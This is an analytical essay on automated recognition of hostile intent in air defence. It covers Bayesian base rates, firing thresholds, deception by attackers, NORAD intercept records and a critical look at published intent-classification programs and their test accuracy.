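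Suppose that at the bend in the airway, flying straight on would add four minutes to an airliner's trip, and turning would add four minutes to an attacker's. If those are the only two choices, the likelihood ratio for flying straight on is exp(4β), with β measured per minute. The ratio is about 55 if β is 1, which is strong evidence of an attack, but only about 1.5 if β is 0.1, which is almost no evidence. The radar data are the same in both cases, and no sensor measures β.

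*Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) describes this family of methods as "grounded in the assumption of agent rationality". The simulation of the five manoeuvres assumes perfectly rational agents. That is a reasonable starting point for a trained pilot who knows where they are. But the captain of the Libyan airliner in 1973 thought he was near Cairo, and a program built on the assumption that he knew his position would have searched for a goal in Sinai.

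Some newer programs allow for mistakes. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that plans only a little way ahead, acts and then plans again. Its program can infer a goal even when the agent fails or has to double back, and it did better than earlier methods that treated mistakes as random noise. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (2021) represents mistaken goals, mistaken plans and badly executed actions separately. That distinction would help in judging the intent of a pilot who means to turn but sets the autopilot wrongly. But the model assumes that the agent and the observer share a picture of the environment, which is not true of a lost aircrew and the crew of a warship.

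### Telling goals from mistakes

A program can infer what a pilot wants only if it knows how well the pilot plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a program cannot learn both from behaviour alone.

This model of a person has two parts. A reward function R represents what the person wants by scoring each action in each situation. A planner p turns R into a policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. The observer knows π completely and has to work out R.

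Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal. More observation cannot help, because under the theorem the observer already knows everything the person would do.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour also fails to identify what the person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner p and the reward function R. One of the simplest explanations is that the person wants nothing and just behaves that way. Another is that the person's only goal is to do exactly what they do. Any sensible explanation (p, R) also has a counterpart, (−p, −R), in which the person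 wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible. The counterpart is about as simple as the original, since it adds only two minus signs. A pilot who wants to hit the ship and flies well produces the same track as one who wants to avoid it and always makes the worst decision for that goal.

These results hold in any programming language that can express such operations briefly. The two researchers also conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this by arguing that human biases are complicated.

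No warship's crew would take the perfectly incompetent pilot seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation is that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that these assumptions, which let people judge one another's goals, cannot come from observing behaviour alone.

Air defence has plenty of such assumptions. Pilots are trained, their fuel is limited, and there may be only six or seven plausible reasons to fly towards a particular ship. Once engineers give a program a list of goals and a rough model of how pilots fly, the theorem no longer prevents it from ranking the goals. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the impossibility theorems concern learning the goals and the behavioural model together, from a single stream of data. An air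 force can also use other data, by studying thousands of ordinary flights alongside the flight plans that state where they were going. The theorem is therefore a poor reason to think that software can never infer a pilot's intent.

A smaller version of the problem remains, because a harmless goal combined with a mistake can produce the same path as a hostile goal pursued correctly, and both explanations are realistic. Choosing between them requires knowing how often crews make that kind of mistake in that place. Flight plans help only if the records include enough crews who got lost. A bad estimate of that frequency matters. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also cites experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors about goals, and a more accurate model reduced them.

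People do not share all their assumptions either. *Investigating Contextual Variations in Aviation Social Intention Recognition*, a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft (Arslan, 2026), gives the example of an aircraft that suddenly changes height. An air traffic controller may see an emergency descent, the flight crew may see a way to avoid bad weather, and a maintenance engineer may suspect a fault. Arslan based the thesis's framework on 58 published papers and has not yet tested it on professionals. The thesis treats all three readings as valid. That goes too far for air defence, because if the crew descended to avoid a storm, the controller was wrong about why. But the example shows that the labels in training data can depend on the labeller's job.

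### Copying an airliner

So far, the pilot has not tried to influence the observer. Researchers call this case keyhole recognition. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) distinguishes it from obstructed recognition, in which the observed agent knows about the observer and deliberately interferes with the recognition. An attacker who expects a ship to be watching belongs in the second group.

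Game theorists would call this a signalling game. One player knows something and chooses what to show, and the other must act on only what it sees. Suppose that 95 per cent of airliners look like airliners to the ship, judging by path, speed and signals, and that 1 per cent of attackers look like airliners by chance. The likelihood ratio for looking like an airliner is then 0.01 ÷ 0.95, or about 1 in 95, which is strong evidence against an attack. If one attacker in ten copies an airliner perfectly, the ratio rises to about 1 in 9. If they all do, it is 1, and the aircraft's appearance is no evidence either way.

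At a ratio of 1, the crew's belief stays as it was. Over a busy civil route, the crew will usually believe the aircraft is harmless, so perfect copying mainly leads to missed attacks. It endangers airliners when a crew that knows about the copying becomes suspicious of everything that looks civil. In the example, occasional copying is enough to cause this, since one copy in ten attacks removes about nine tenths of the reassurance.

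The objection is that copying is hard enough to keep the ratio below 1. Electronic signals are the easiest thing to copy. According to the Taipei Times (2026), a large Chinese military drone has made at least 23 flights over the South China Sea since August 2025 while transmitting the identities of other aircraft, among them a Belarusian cargo plane and a British Typhoon fighter. Analysts think China may be testing decoys for an invasion of Taiwan. The copying was far from perfect, because the flights also carried a call sign that observers already associated with the drone, and a long-endurance drone still flies differently from a Typhoon when it transmits a Typhoon's identity.

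An attacker that flies like an airliner has to accept an airliner's route, height and speed, which may be poor ones for an attack and may give the defender longer to look. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) contrasts deception through movement with deception on computer networks, where false signals take little effort to produce. In the paper's game, an attacker moves towards one of two targets. The defender does not know which, and must divide its resources between them as the attacker moves. It updates its belief about the target by Bayes' rule, knowing that the attacker may be bluffing.

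The defender's best strategy is to commit resources to the likelier target only in proportion to the new progress the attacker makes towards it, and to put the rest into the other. Against this defence, an attacker heading for the likelier target gains nothing by deception, but one heading for the other target still can, and the defender's estimate may stay at 50:50 until the paths to the two targets diverge. How much an attacker can gain by deception depends on the map, and in some layouts it is best to go straight to the target. In this game an attack is certain and only the target is secret, whereas a ship's crew must also consider that there may be no attack.

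The laws of armed conflict also forbid combatants to pretend to be civilians in order to deceive an adversary, a war crime known as perfidy. It is uncertain how far this deters anyone. In September 2025 a US military aircraft attacked a boat that the government accused of smuggling drugs, killing 11 people. Officials confirmed in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. plane used in boat strike was made to look like civilian* (2026) that the aircraft had civilian-looking paint and no visible weapons. *US disguised military aircraft used in boat strikes* describes the allegation that this was perfidy, and *Perfidious planes?* (2026) disputes it. Whatever the legal answer, such a disguise harms genuine civil aircraft, because their appearance becomes less reassuring to everyone else.

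### Software against deception

Attempts to detect deception automatically go back at least two decades. In 2005 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested a program called RAID in a simulated battle between infantry and insurgents in a city. Ownby and Kott (2006), in *Reading the Mind of the Enemy*, compared it with a staff of four experienced people. The insurgent players attempted nine feints. The program spotted four and the human staff spotted three, a difference that was not statistically significant.

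Both sides had complete and accurate information about where every unit was, which no air defender has. The program predicted where enemy teams would go with half the average error of the human staff, yet it missed more than half the feints. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2005) treats recognising an opponent's plan and discovering a deception as separate problems. The trial fits that view, although nine feints in a ground battle are weak evidence of how today's software would perform against aircraft.

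More recent research has concentrated on the deceiver, using programs to find routes that hide an agent's destination. Researchers in this field, called deceptive path planning, usually assume that the observer is passive and expects the shortest path, as *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) does. A real defender, though, could learn from experience. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an observer that learned from past trips in simple grid worlds. Existing methods of deception stopped working as the observer learned, but a deceiver that anticipated the learning could keep deceiving it.

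In these trials, the observer received the full path and the true destination after every trip. A warship's crew seldom gets such feedback. If an aircraft flies past and goes home, the crew may never find out whether it was on a patrol, a rehearsal or a cancelled attack. Actual attacks are too rare to provide many examples.

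## How sure a system must be before firing

The warship's crew must combine the likelihood ratio for an aircraft that flew straight on (57 or about 18) with the base rate to get a probability of attack. To decide whether to fire, the crew also needs to know how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Bayes' rule when attackers are rare

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 9 mean one attacker for every nine harmless aircraft, which is a probability of 10%. The rule is:

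odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A hypothetical classifier flags 93% of attackers and wrongly flags 7% of everything else. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a track is an attacker by about 13.3, the likelihood ratio (0.93 ÷ 0.07). If one track in 10,000 is an attacker, a flagged track still has only about a 0.13% chance of being one. In a million tracks, the classifier would flag 93 of the 100 attackers and 69,993 harmless aircraft, so a crew that fired at every flagged track would fire at about 750 harmless aircraft for each attacker.

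If one track in ten is an attacker, a track flagged by the same classifier, with the same accuracy, has about a 60% chance of being an attacker.

A single accuracy figure gives the share of all answers that were right, so it does not separate missed attacks from false alarms. If one tracked object in 10,000 were an attacker, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) reports 93% accuracy for a program that predicts intent, but its simulated data contain as many air-to-air missiles as airliners.

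The training data can also distort the probability that a program displays. Training it on equal numbers of attackers and harmless aircraft builds in a base rate of one half. If the program then displays a 93% probability of attack, the correct figure for the sky with one attacker in 10,000 aircraft is again 0.13%. Engineers can easily correct the figure if they know the real base rate.

### Combining several flags

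A low base rate is not hopeless, because several pieces of evidence can overcome it. If each new flag is as strong as the first and independent of the others, the crew multiplies by 13.3 each time:

| Independent flags | Probability of attack if one track in 10,000 is an attacker | If one in ten is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.13% | 60% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 95% |
| 3 | 19% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 76% | 99.97% |

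Independent here means that, for a harmless aircraft, an error in one check does not make an error in the next more likely. Four programs that use the same faulty radar height are not independent, and neither are four ships that received the same wrong label over a data link.

Even a rare fault shared by all the checks greatly lowers the probability that a flagged aircraft is attacking. Suppose each check still flags 7% of harmless aircraft, but one harmless track in a hundred has a fault that makes every check flag it. After four flags, the probability of attack is about 0.7%, instead of 76%. More checks of the same kind cannot raise it above 1%, because there are 100 faulty harmless tracks for every attacker. Only evidence that the fault does not affect, such as a fighter pilot's view of the aircraft, can distinguish an attacker from these harmless tracks.

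Successive readings from one sensor need similar care. Bhutia and colleagues' program judges intent every second, and the simulated aircraft can start or stop attacking in mid-flight. When the researchers combined the judgments by a standard rule that treats each as fresh evidence about one fixed intent, accuracy fell from 93% to 85%. They attribute the drop to "overcommitment to early evidence". Their own method discards the accumulated evidence when a new judgment conflicts with it too strongly, and with it accuracy stayed at 93%.

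### How many intruders are attackers

NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that guards North American airspace, publishes some of the counts needed to estimate a base rate. Its commander told the Senate that in 2025 its fighters took off 77 times, and were diverted from airborne patrols another 136 times, to identify unauthorised aircraft and escort them away from Washington and temporary restricted areas (Guillot, 2026, *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot*). They also intercepted long-range Russian aircraft 16 times. Guillot mentions no attack by any of these aircraft.

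Most of the intruders seem to be private pilots who made a mistake. On 19 July 2026, more than ten private aircraft entered restricted airspace in New Jersey, and NORAD sent fighters to intercept three of them (NORAD, 2026). The fighters used flares in two of the intercepts to get the pilot's attention, and all the aircraft left safely. Pilots broke restrictions over Miami six times in one day that March (Scott, 2026, *NORAD INTERCEPTS AIRCRAFT VIOLATING TEMPORARY FLIGHT RESTRICTED AIRSPACE OVER MIAMI*). NORAD has intercepted more than 60 aircraft near Donald Trump's Florida home since January 2025 (Lopez, 2026, *More than 60 aircraft intercepted near Mar-a-Lago since Trump's return to office*). After 15 incursions in early June, NORAD's director of operations said that pilots could prevent most violations by planning their flights properly (AVweb, *NORAD Responds To More Than A Dozen NY/NJ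 TFR Violations*).

These figures put only an upper limit on the base rate. If none of the 213 responses in 2025 involved an attacker, the share of attackers among such intruders is probably below 1.4%, or one in 71, at the usual 95% confidence level. But a share of one in a million would also fit the record. After one flag from the hypothetical classifier, the probability of attack would be 16% if the share were 1.4% and about 0.001% if it were one in a million. The share of attackers among all aircraft, including those that obey the rules, must be lower than among these intruders.

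Even in war, harmless tracks can vastly outnumber attackers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile. It estimated that the roughly 60 deployed batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could kill someone.

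Drones are harder to count. The authorities can question a private pilot who has landed, but a drone may leave, and Guillot acknowledged in his statement that it is difficult to determine who owns one. He reported 350 drone detections across 100 US military installations in 2024, according to Air University. By March 2026 US forces were defeating about a quarter of the drones they detected, up from almost none a year before (Military Times' *US countered drone threat over ‘strategic’ installation* (2026)).

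The base rate also depends on what counts as an attack. By September 2026, US forces had shot down more than 300 drones along the Mexican border that year, and their command linked the drones to smuggling and surveillance, according to Vanguard's *US shoots down over 300 cartel drones along Mexico border* (2026). Mexico's defence secretary said migrant smugglers mainly used them to find unguarded stretches of the border. Very few of these drones may qualify as attackers if the term means a drone about to strike something, but many do if it includes any drone that watches soldiers.

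### The firing threshold

Let p be the probability that the aircraft is attacking. Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm, meaning a shot at a harmless aircraft, and C_missed the cost of a missed attack. The expected cost of firing is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of holding fire is p × C_missed. Firing is the better choice when:

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_missed

which rearranges to:

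p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

This is a case of the general rule for classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. C_missed should include only the harm that the shot would prevent. If a close-in gun would probably stop the attacker anyway, C_missed is smaller and the threshold is higher.

Suppose the aircraft near the warship is either an attacker or an airliner with 200 people aboard, and an attack would kill 50 sailors on average. If every life counts equally, the threshold for firing is a 200 / (200 + 50), or 80%, probability that the aircraft is an attacker. If an attack would kill 300 sailors on average, the threshold falls to 40%.

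With a base rate of one in ten, the crew that calculated a ratio of 57 would put the probability of attack at 86%, above the 80% threshold, and fire. The crew that allowed for visiting fighters and calculated a ratio of 18 would put it at 67% and hold fire. With a base rate of one in 10,000, even a ratio of 57 gives a probability of only 0.6%, and reaching 80% would take a ratio of about 40,000.

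The threshold can be far lower for a small drone near a base. Suppose that wrongly destroying a hobbyist's drone costs $10,000, including compensation, and a missed attack would destroy a $10 million aircraft on the ground. The threshold is then about 0.1%. A single flag from the hypothetical classifier would be far too weak to justify firing on an airliner, but it is enough here. Even if only one drone in 10,000 is an attacker, the flag raises the probability of an attack to 0.13%, which is above the threshold.

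That conclusion depends on having counted all the consequences of a false alarm. If the shot also had a 1% chance of killing a bystander, and the base valued that life at $10 million, the threshold would rise to about 1.1% and one flag would no longer justify firing. Other consequences are easy to miss. In February 2026, US border officers at Fort Bliss, Texas, used a military laser to shoot down metallic party balloons they had mistaken for cartel drones. Nobody had coordinated the shot with the civil aviation authority, which temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport (The Cipher Brief, *Defending the Homeland*).

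### The value of waiting

Besides firing or deciding not to fire, the crew can often wait for more evidence, but waiting leaves fewer chances to intercept.

Return to the warship, with 200 people on the airliner and 300 deaths if an attack succeeds. At 30 miles the crew can fire one missile and, if it misses, another. Each has an 80% chance of hitting. If the crew waits for the bend in the airway, it has time for only one. As before, 95% of attackers and 10% of harmless aircraft fly straight on there, and a crew that waits fires only if the aircraft does so. The expected deaths are:

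| Probability of attack at 30 miles | Fire now | Wait for the bend | Decide not to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 183 | 19 | 15 |
| 50% | 102 | 44 | 150 |
| 90% | 30 | 66 | 270 |

Waiting is best when the probability is between about 7% and 75%, so two thresholds replace the single threshold of 40%. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives a similar pair for medicine. Below the lower threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the higher one, the doctor should treat without further tests.

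Waiting loses its advantage if the attacker can strike before the bend. At a 50% probability of attack, waiting is still the better choice as long as fewer than about half of attackers would launch their missiles before that point. The range of the attacker's weapons may therefore matter more to this decision than a better classifier.

The two thresholds also move closer together as a deadline approaches. Frazier and Yu proved in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* that the range of probabilities in which it is worth gathering more evidence shrinks and finally disappears. In the warship example, the thresholds meet at 40% when only one chance to fire remains.

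Lack of time is a reason for a crew to stop waiting, but it does not lower the 40% threshold for firing. In Frazier and Yu's model, an observer who misses the deadline incurs a penalty whichever answer is right, and that penalty must be at least half the penalty for a wrong answer. But a crew that runs out of time with a harmless aircraft incurs no penalty, because not firing was the right decision.

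If a late shot is as good as an early one, the crew should wait as long as it can. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) shows that when only a fixed deadline matters, the best statistical test may give no positive verdict before that deadline. In a raid by several missiles, though, waiting can mean fewer shots. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) models air defence as a series of rounds with a limited number of shots in each, so a ship that lets a round pass cannot make up those shots later.

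### Who chooses the numbers

Higher command already influences the threshold when it sets weapons control to "free", "tight" or "hold". The threshold depends on how much weight each possible loss is given, which is a moral and political choice. If a navy counted each airline passenger as half a sailor, the 80% threshold would drop to 67%. Some people would reject the calculation altogether, as the German court did when it refused to let the state sacrifice passengers to save people on the ground.

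Engineers can also set the threshold without a commander noticing. Elkan proved that changing the proportion of harmless examples in the training data can give a classifier the right threshold for the relative harm of false alarms and missed threats. To make a program that flags anything above 50% behave as if its threshold were 80%, engineers would use four times as many harmless examples, and the commander would see only that the program flags fewer aircraft.

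The person responsible for deciding whether to fire may also not be the one harmed by the decision. The new US drone policy gives base commanders more discretion to act. A commander may expect blame for a missed attack, while airline passengers bear much of the disruption from a closed airport. That gives the commander a reason to set the threshold for firing too low.

The base rate of attacks changes with the political situation. Guillot says that NORAD's mission shifted from Soviet bombers to hijacked airliners after September 2001, and that security measures have since reduced much of the threat to commercial aircraft. Hours into the US-Israeli offensive against Iran in 2026, a US team defeated a drone over a strategic American base. The war was a good reason to think an attack was more likely, but it did not change what any particular hobbyist was doing with a drone.

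An alert therefore makes every aircraft look more suspicious at once. Suppose 500 airliners cross a region in a day and the hypothetical classifier wrongly flags 35 of them. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the estimated probability that each flagged airliner is an attacker is 0.13%. If a command raises the assumed base rate to one in 100, the estimate rises to about 12%, even though the airliners' behaviour has not changed. Under a 10% threshold, all 35 would become targets on the same day.

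A warning may also justify a smaller change than it seems to. Even if intelligence officers were certain that exactly one of 500 aircraft would attack that day, a flagged aircraft would have only a 2.6% probability of being the attacker. Knowing the route or the hour would help much more than a general warning.

### Consistency and fear

Defenders of automation can reply that a frightened crew is unlikely to do this arithmetic. Software gives the same answer for the same evidence, whether or not another ship was hit that morning. Engineers can run it on thousands of recorded flights and count the false alarms before anyone relies on it. A commander who decides that 40% is too low can raise it for every unit. These are real advantages, especially in a missile raid, where the base rate is high and there is no time for discussion.

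But software applies a wrong assumption just as consistently. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating procedures in 2003 were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft, and Patriots fired on some of them. The board recommended giving operators more control. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the US Army no longer uses Patriot's automatic mode because of past friendly-fire incidents, though the system still has it.

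This experience shows that applying a threshold consistently helps only if someone has correctly judged the harm from each kind of error and the base rate of attackers in the airspace. Around Washington, a year of intercepts is compatible with anything from one attacker in 71 intruders to one in a million, so a program could apply an 80% threshold perfectly and still have no reliable probability to compare with it. The experience does not show that a crew would choose a better threshold, because fear can spread through a whole force during an alert and crews may share the same wrong idea of the base rate.

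## What intent-recognition software does and how well it has been tested

Intent-recognition software is meant to estimate the probability of attack, which can then be compared with a firing threshold, or at least to assign a label such as "hostile". One way to design it is to find out how experienced officers judge a track and have the program do the same.

### The cues officers use

The US Navy began studying those judgments closely after two opposite errors in the late 1980s. The frigate USS Stark failed to identify an attacker, and the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises studies of navy personnel who had averaged three and a half years at sea in air defence jobs on Aegis ships.

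The researchers found 18 cues, of which a participant typically used between 6 and 13 to assess an aircraft. They weighted each cue by how often people used it and how early. The top six, in order, were:

1. the country the aircraft probably came from
2. its IFF signals
3. intelligence reports
4. its altitude
5. how close it was to a civil air route
6. its radar emissions

Speed, course and distance ranked lower. Most of the top six depend on information other than the aircraft's movement, such as a map, a radio reply or a report from elsewhere.

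Participants first decided what kind of aircraft the track was, such as an airliner or a fighter, rather than simply adding up the evidence. That decision gave them what the researchers call a template, a set of cues to check with a normal range for each and a starting level of threat. When a value fell outside its range, participants explained it away or proposed a purpose for it in about 36% of cases. The researchers found no evidence that anyone switched to a different template. An officer who initially mistakes an airliner for a fighter may therefore check the wrong cues. Yet a single unexpected value in one of the top six cues was often enough to change the threat rating, whatever the overall pattern.

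Liebhaber and Feher describe a program, built on these habits, that rates each track from 1 to 7. Near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and 500 knots adds 1.8. The program checks the top six cues and looks at others only if one of the six is unexpected. Its ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced participants, so the two sets shared about half their variation. The published significance level suggests that the comparison covered only about ten tracks.

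The paper places the program "within the range of human expert variability" but gives no figure for that range. If the officers disagreed widely, that standard would be easy to meet. The program rated enemy aircraft higher than friendly ones, as the officers did, but the paper includes no check on whether the highly rated aircraft went on to attack, so agreement with the officers doesn't show that the ratings were right.

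Officers who commented on the proposed display wanted it to show "high", "medium" or "low" rather than a number, which they thought would imply more precision than the judgment had. These labels are reasonable for a display that directs attention, but a crew cannot compare "high" with an 80% threshold.

### Rules, networks and learned weights

The navy program is a rule system. The meaning of a cue depends on the other cues present, so an engineer must write a separate rule for every combination that matters.

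A Bayesian network handles some of these combinations. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect. In an invented example, one harmless aircraft in 100 has an electrical failure that silences both its transponder and its radio. Of the rest, 2% have a silent transponder and 10% do not answer the radio, independently. Attackers keep each device silent 90% of the time, also independently. A program that treats the two silences as independent evidence gets a likelihood ratio of about 250 in favour of an attack. A network that includes electrical failure as a cause of both gets about 68. The network does better only because someone thought of electrical failure and estimated how common it is.

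In *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment*, Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues estimate threat from evidence about both intent and capability. They use an evidential network, a related kind of network in which evidence can support a set of possibilities without favouring any one of them.

Neural networks replace the engineer's tables with weights learned from examples. In *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks*, Taşdemir and Atan (2026) aim to automate both threat assessment and target assignment, using a method that also fills in missing data. Filling in data needs care in air defence because a missing item may be a reply that the aircraft never sent. Its absence is then evidence, which an estimated value would hide. A neural network can find combinations of cues that no officer would name, but it needs many tracks labelled with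 the right answer, which someone has to decide.

### From radar readings to a label

The program that Bhutia and colleagues published in 2026 combines learned classifiers, evidence fusion and handwritten rules. They designed it for a combat pilot facing one other aircraft, rather than a ship's crew.

The program cuts 20 seconds of track into one-second windows of 50 readings each. It identifies the type of aircraft from its velocity, acceleration, altitude, turn rate and radar echo strength. Three classifiers process each window: a simple neural network, a support vector machine (which draws boundaries between classes) and a neural network that takes the readings in order. Each gives a probability for eight types: bomber, airliner, fighter, air-to-air missile, military helicopter, civil helicopter, small civil aircraft and small drone. On their own, the classifiers were right 81%, 76% and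 74% of the time.

Next, the program discounts each classifier's output by that classifier's known error rate. It also allows for two pairs of aircraft that are hard to tell apart: bombers and airliners, and military and civil helicopters. The closer the two probabilities in a pair are, the more of their sum the program moves to a third category, "either". If a classifier gives 0.45 to bomber and 0.35 to airliner, the program moves 0.70 to "either" and leaves 0.06 on bomber and 0.04 on airliner.

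The program must then combine classifiers that disagree. A simpler set of invented numbers shows how:

| | Bomber | Airliner | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Second classifier | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Combined by Dempster's rule | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Combined by the 2026 rule | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Both rules begin by multiplying every entry for the first classifier by every entry for the second. Three products count towards bomber, for a total of 0.31: bomber with bomber (0.5 × 0.3), bomber with "either" (0.5 × 0.2), and "either" with bomber (0.2 × 0.3). Airliner also gets 0.31, and "either" gets 0.04. The remaining 0.34 comes from contradictions, where an entry for bomber is multiplied by one for airliner.

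Dempster's rule, the standard method, discards the contradictions and scales up the rest. The result is near-certainty that the answer is one of the two, with no way to choose between them. An older alternative, Yager's rule, moves the 0.34 to "could be any type". The 2026 rule moves it to "either", so the disagreement between the classifiers stays visible and the pilot still learns that the object is not a missile. This is the most useful of the three for a decision to fire. It is a modest form of abstention, though the program still cannot tell the crew whether the object is a bomber or an airliner.

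The program combines the result with those of earlier windows and moves on to intent. Three rules from fighter tactics define an attack:

- The distance between the two aircraft is shrinking.
- The other aircraft's nose points towards the pilot's own aircraft, within an angle that depends on their positions.
- If the other aircraft is behind, its heading is within 90 degrees of the pilot's own.

A decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no tests, receives the share of each second for which each rule held. It also receives the belief assigned to three groups of aircraft types. The team's definitions of the labels it learns come to this:

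| Type of aircraft | Attacking | Not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber, fighter, air-to-air missile | Hostile | Suspicious |
| Military helicopter, small drone | Hostile or suspicious | Non-hostile |
| Airliner, civil helicopter, small civil aircraft | Suspicious | Non-hostile |

The definitions of "hostile" and "suspicious" overlap in the middle row, although the team classes an attacking military helicopter as hostile in its example. The program also assigns belief in "either bomber or airliner" to this middle group. If an airliner turned towards the pilot and the program could not distinguish it from a bomber, the definitions would allow the program to class it as hostile.

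### How well the program did

Bhutia and colleagues generated 500 flights for each of the eight types and kept a fifth of them for testing. The combined program identified the type correctly 88% of the time, compared with 85% when the team used Dempster's rule throughout. It labelled intent correctly 93% of the time.

Accuracy varied widely by type. The program correctly identified more than 95% of the missiles and small drones from the first second, and over 75% of the bombers, fighters, civil helicopters and small civil aircraft. Results for airliners and military helicopters took longer to settle, doing so between the second window and the tenth. The new rule reduced the number of misclassified bomber windows from 475 to 251. If the test flights were evenly divided among the types, there were 2,000 bomber windows in total, and the error rate fell from about 24% to 13%.

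The team counted an answer as correct if the most strongly supported option included the true type, so "either bomber or airliner" was correct whether the aircraft was a bomber or an airliner. Some of the improvement may come from the program giving that answer more often, which reflects the ambiguity but does not identify the aircraft.

The simulated aircraft also explain much of the pattern. The team set limits on how each type could fly, and small drones were limited to 20 to 50 metres a second, slower than every other type except helicopters. Bombers and airliners had the same speed range, 75 to 105 metres a second (270 to 380 kilometres an hour), which is less than half an airliner's usual cruising speed. The program has therefore never been tested on airliners at cruising speed, the speed at which most would pass a warship or a combat aircraft.

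### What 93% accuracy in intent means

The larger problem is that the labels did not reflect any pilot's purpose. The team labelled a window "attacking" if it met the three geometric rules, then gave the program the results of the same rules as inputs. The inputs therefore already contained most of the definition the program had to recover. A plain decision tree, with no fusion over time, also scored 93%. Since the inputs largely settled the geometry, many of the remaining errors probably came from misidentifying the type of aircraft.

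A fighter that closes from behind can meet all three rules and count as hostile, whether its pilot means to shoot or only to read the other aircraft's markings. Under these definitions, an airliner could never count as hostile, even if hijackers were aiming it at a city, and a bomber could never count as non-hostile, even if it were flying home. The 93% figure measures how often the program applied these definitions correctly, not how often a pilot labelled "hostile" would have attacked.

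Fusion over time did raise the probability that the program gave to its correct answers. The team presents this as an advantage, but it is one only if the higher probabilities are justified. If a window gives 0.6 to "hostile", 0.2 to "non-hostile" and 0.2 to "unknown", combining it with a second, identical window by Dempster's rule raises "hostile" to 0.79, and adding a third raises it to 0.89. If the three windows show the same aircraft on the same course, they are not independent evidence, and the crew should not be much surer than before.

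The team also tested the program with random errors in its inputs. Accuracy for intent fell from 93% to 87% at a noise level of 0.3, on a scale that went up to 0.7, and to 81% at 0.5. This is useful evidence of how the program handles poor sensors, but weak evidence of how it would handle an opponent, who would choose the most misleading errors. Bhutia and colleagues acknowledge that the program does not model deception or cooperation between aircraft.

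### Comparing it with other programs

It is hard to say whether 93% is a good score for the field. Bhutia and colleagues point out that researchers use custom datasets that define intent differently, and that there is no common public benchmark. They therefore compare their method with simpler versions of itself.

Definitions of intent vary widely among the 11 earlier studies listed in a survey table by Kaza and colleagues. One study sorts military aircraft into "cruise" and "attack", another sorts drones into smuggling, suicide attack and surveillance, and a third predicts only whether a drone will enter, leave or remain in an area. Nobody can rank these programs by accuracy, because they use different categories.

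Three recent programs illustrate the same difficulty. The first is Kaza and colleagues' own drone classifier. *DroneShield-AI* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a low-cost system that sorts drone flights into six kinds. *Attack Intent Inference of Hypersonic Glide Vehicle* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting which target a manoeuvring hypersonic weapon will strike.

| Program | Possible answers | Result in simulation |
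|---|---|---|
| Bhutia and colleagues | Hostile, suspicious, non-hostile | 93% |
| Kaza and colleagues | Attack, surveillance, harmless | 78% to 83% after 5 seconds, 91% to 94% after 15 |
| Bayizere | Six, from delivery to coordinated attack | 95%, against 90% for simple statistics |
| Nam and colleagues | One of several known targets | More accurate and faster than earlier methods |

The test by Kaza and colleagues shows how much ten more seconds of observation can help. In one simulated attack, the version that used five-second observation windows rated surveillance as increasingly likely, while the version that used 15-second windows eventually recognised the attack. However, a drone flying at 25 metres a second covers another 250 metres in those ten seconds.

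The simulated attackers were also easy to identify by speed. They flew at 15 to 25 metres a second, while harmless drones flew at 5 to 12 and surveillance drones at 5 to 15. Apart from radar error, a rule that labelled anything faster than 15 metres a second as an attacker would have identified nearly every attack. The published accuracy does not show how the classifier would treat a slow attacker or a hobbyist's fast drone.

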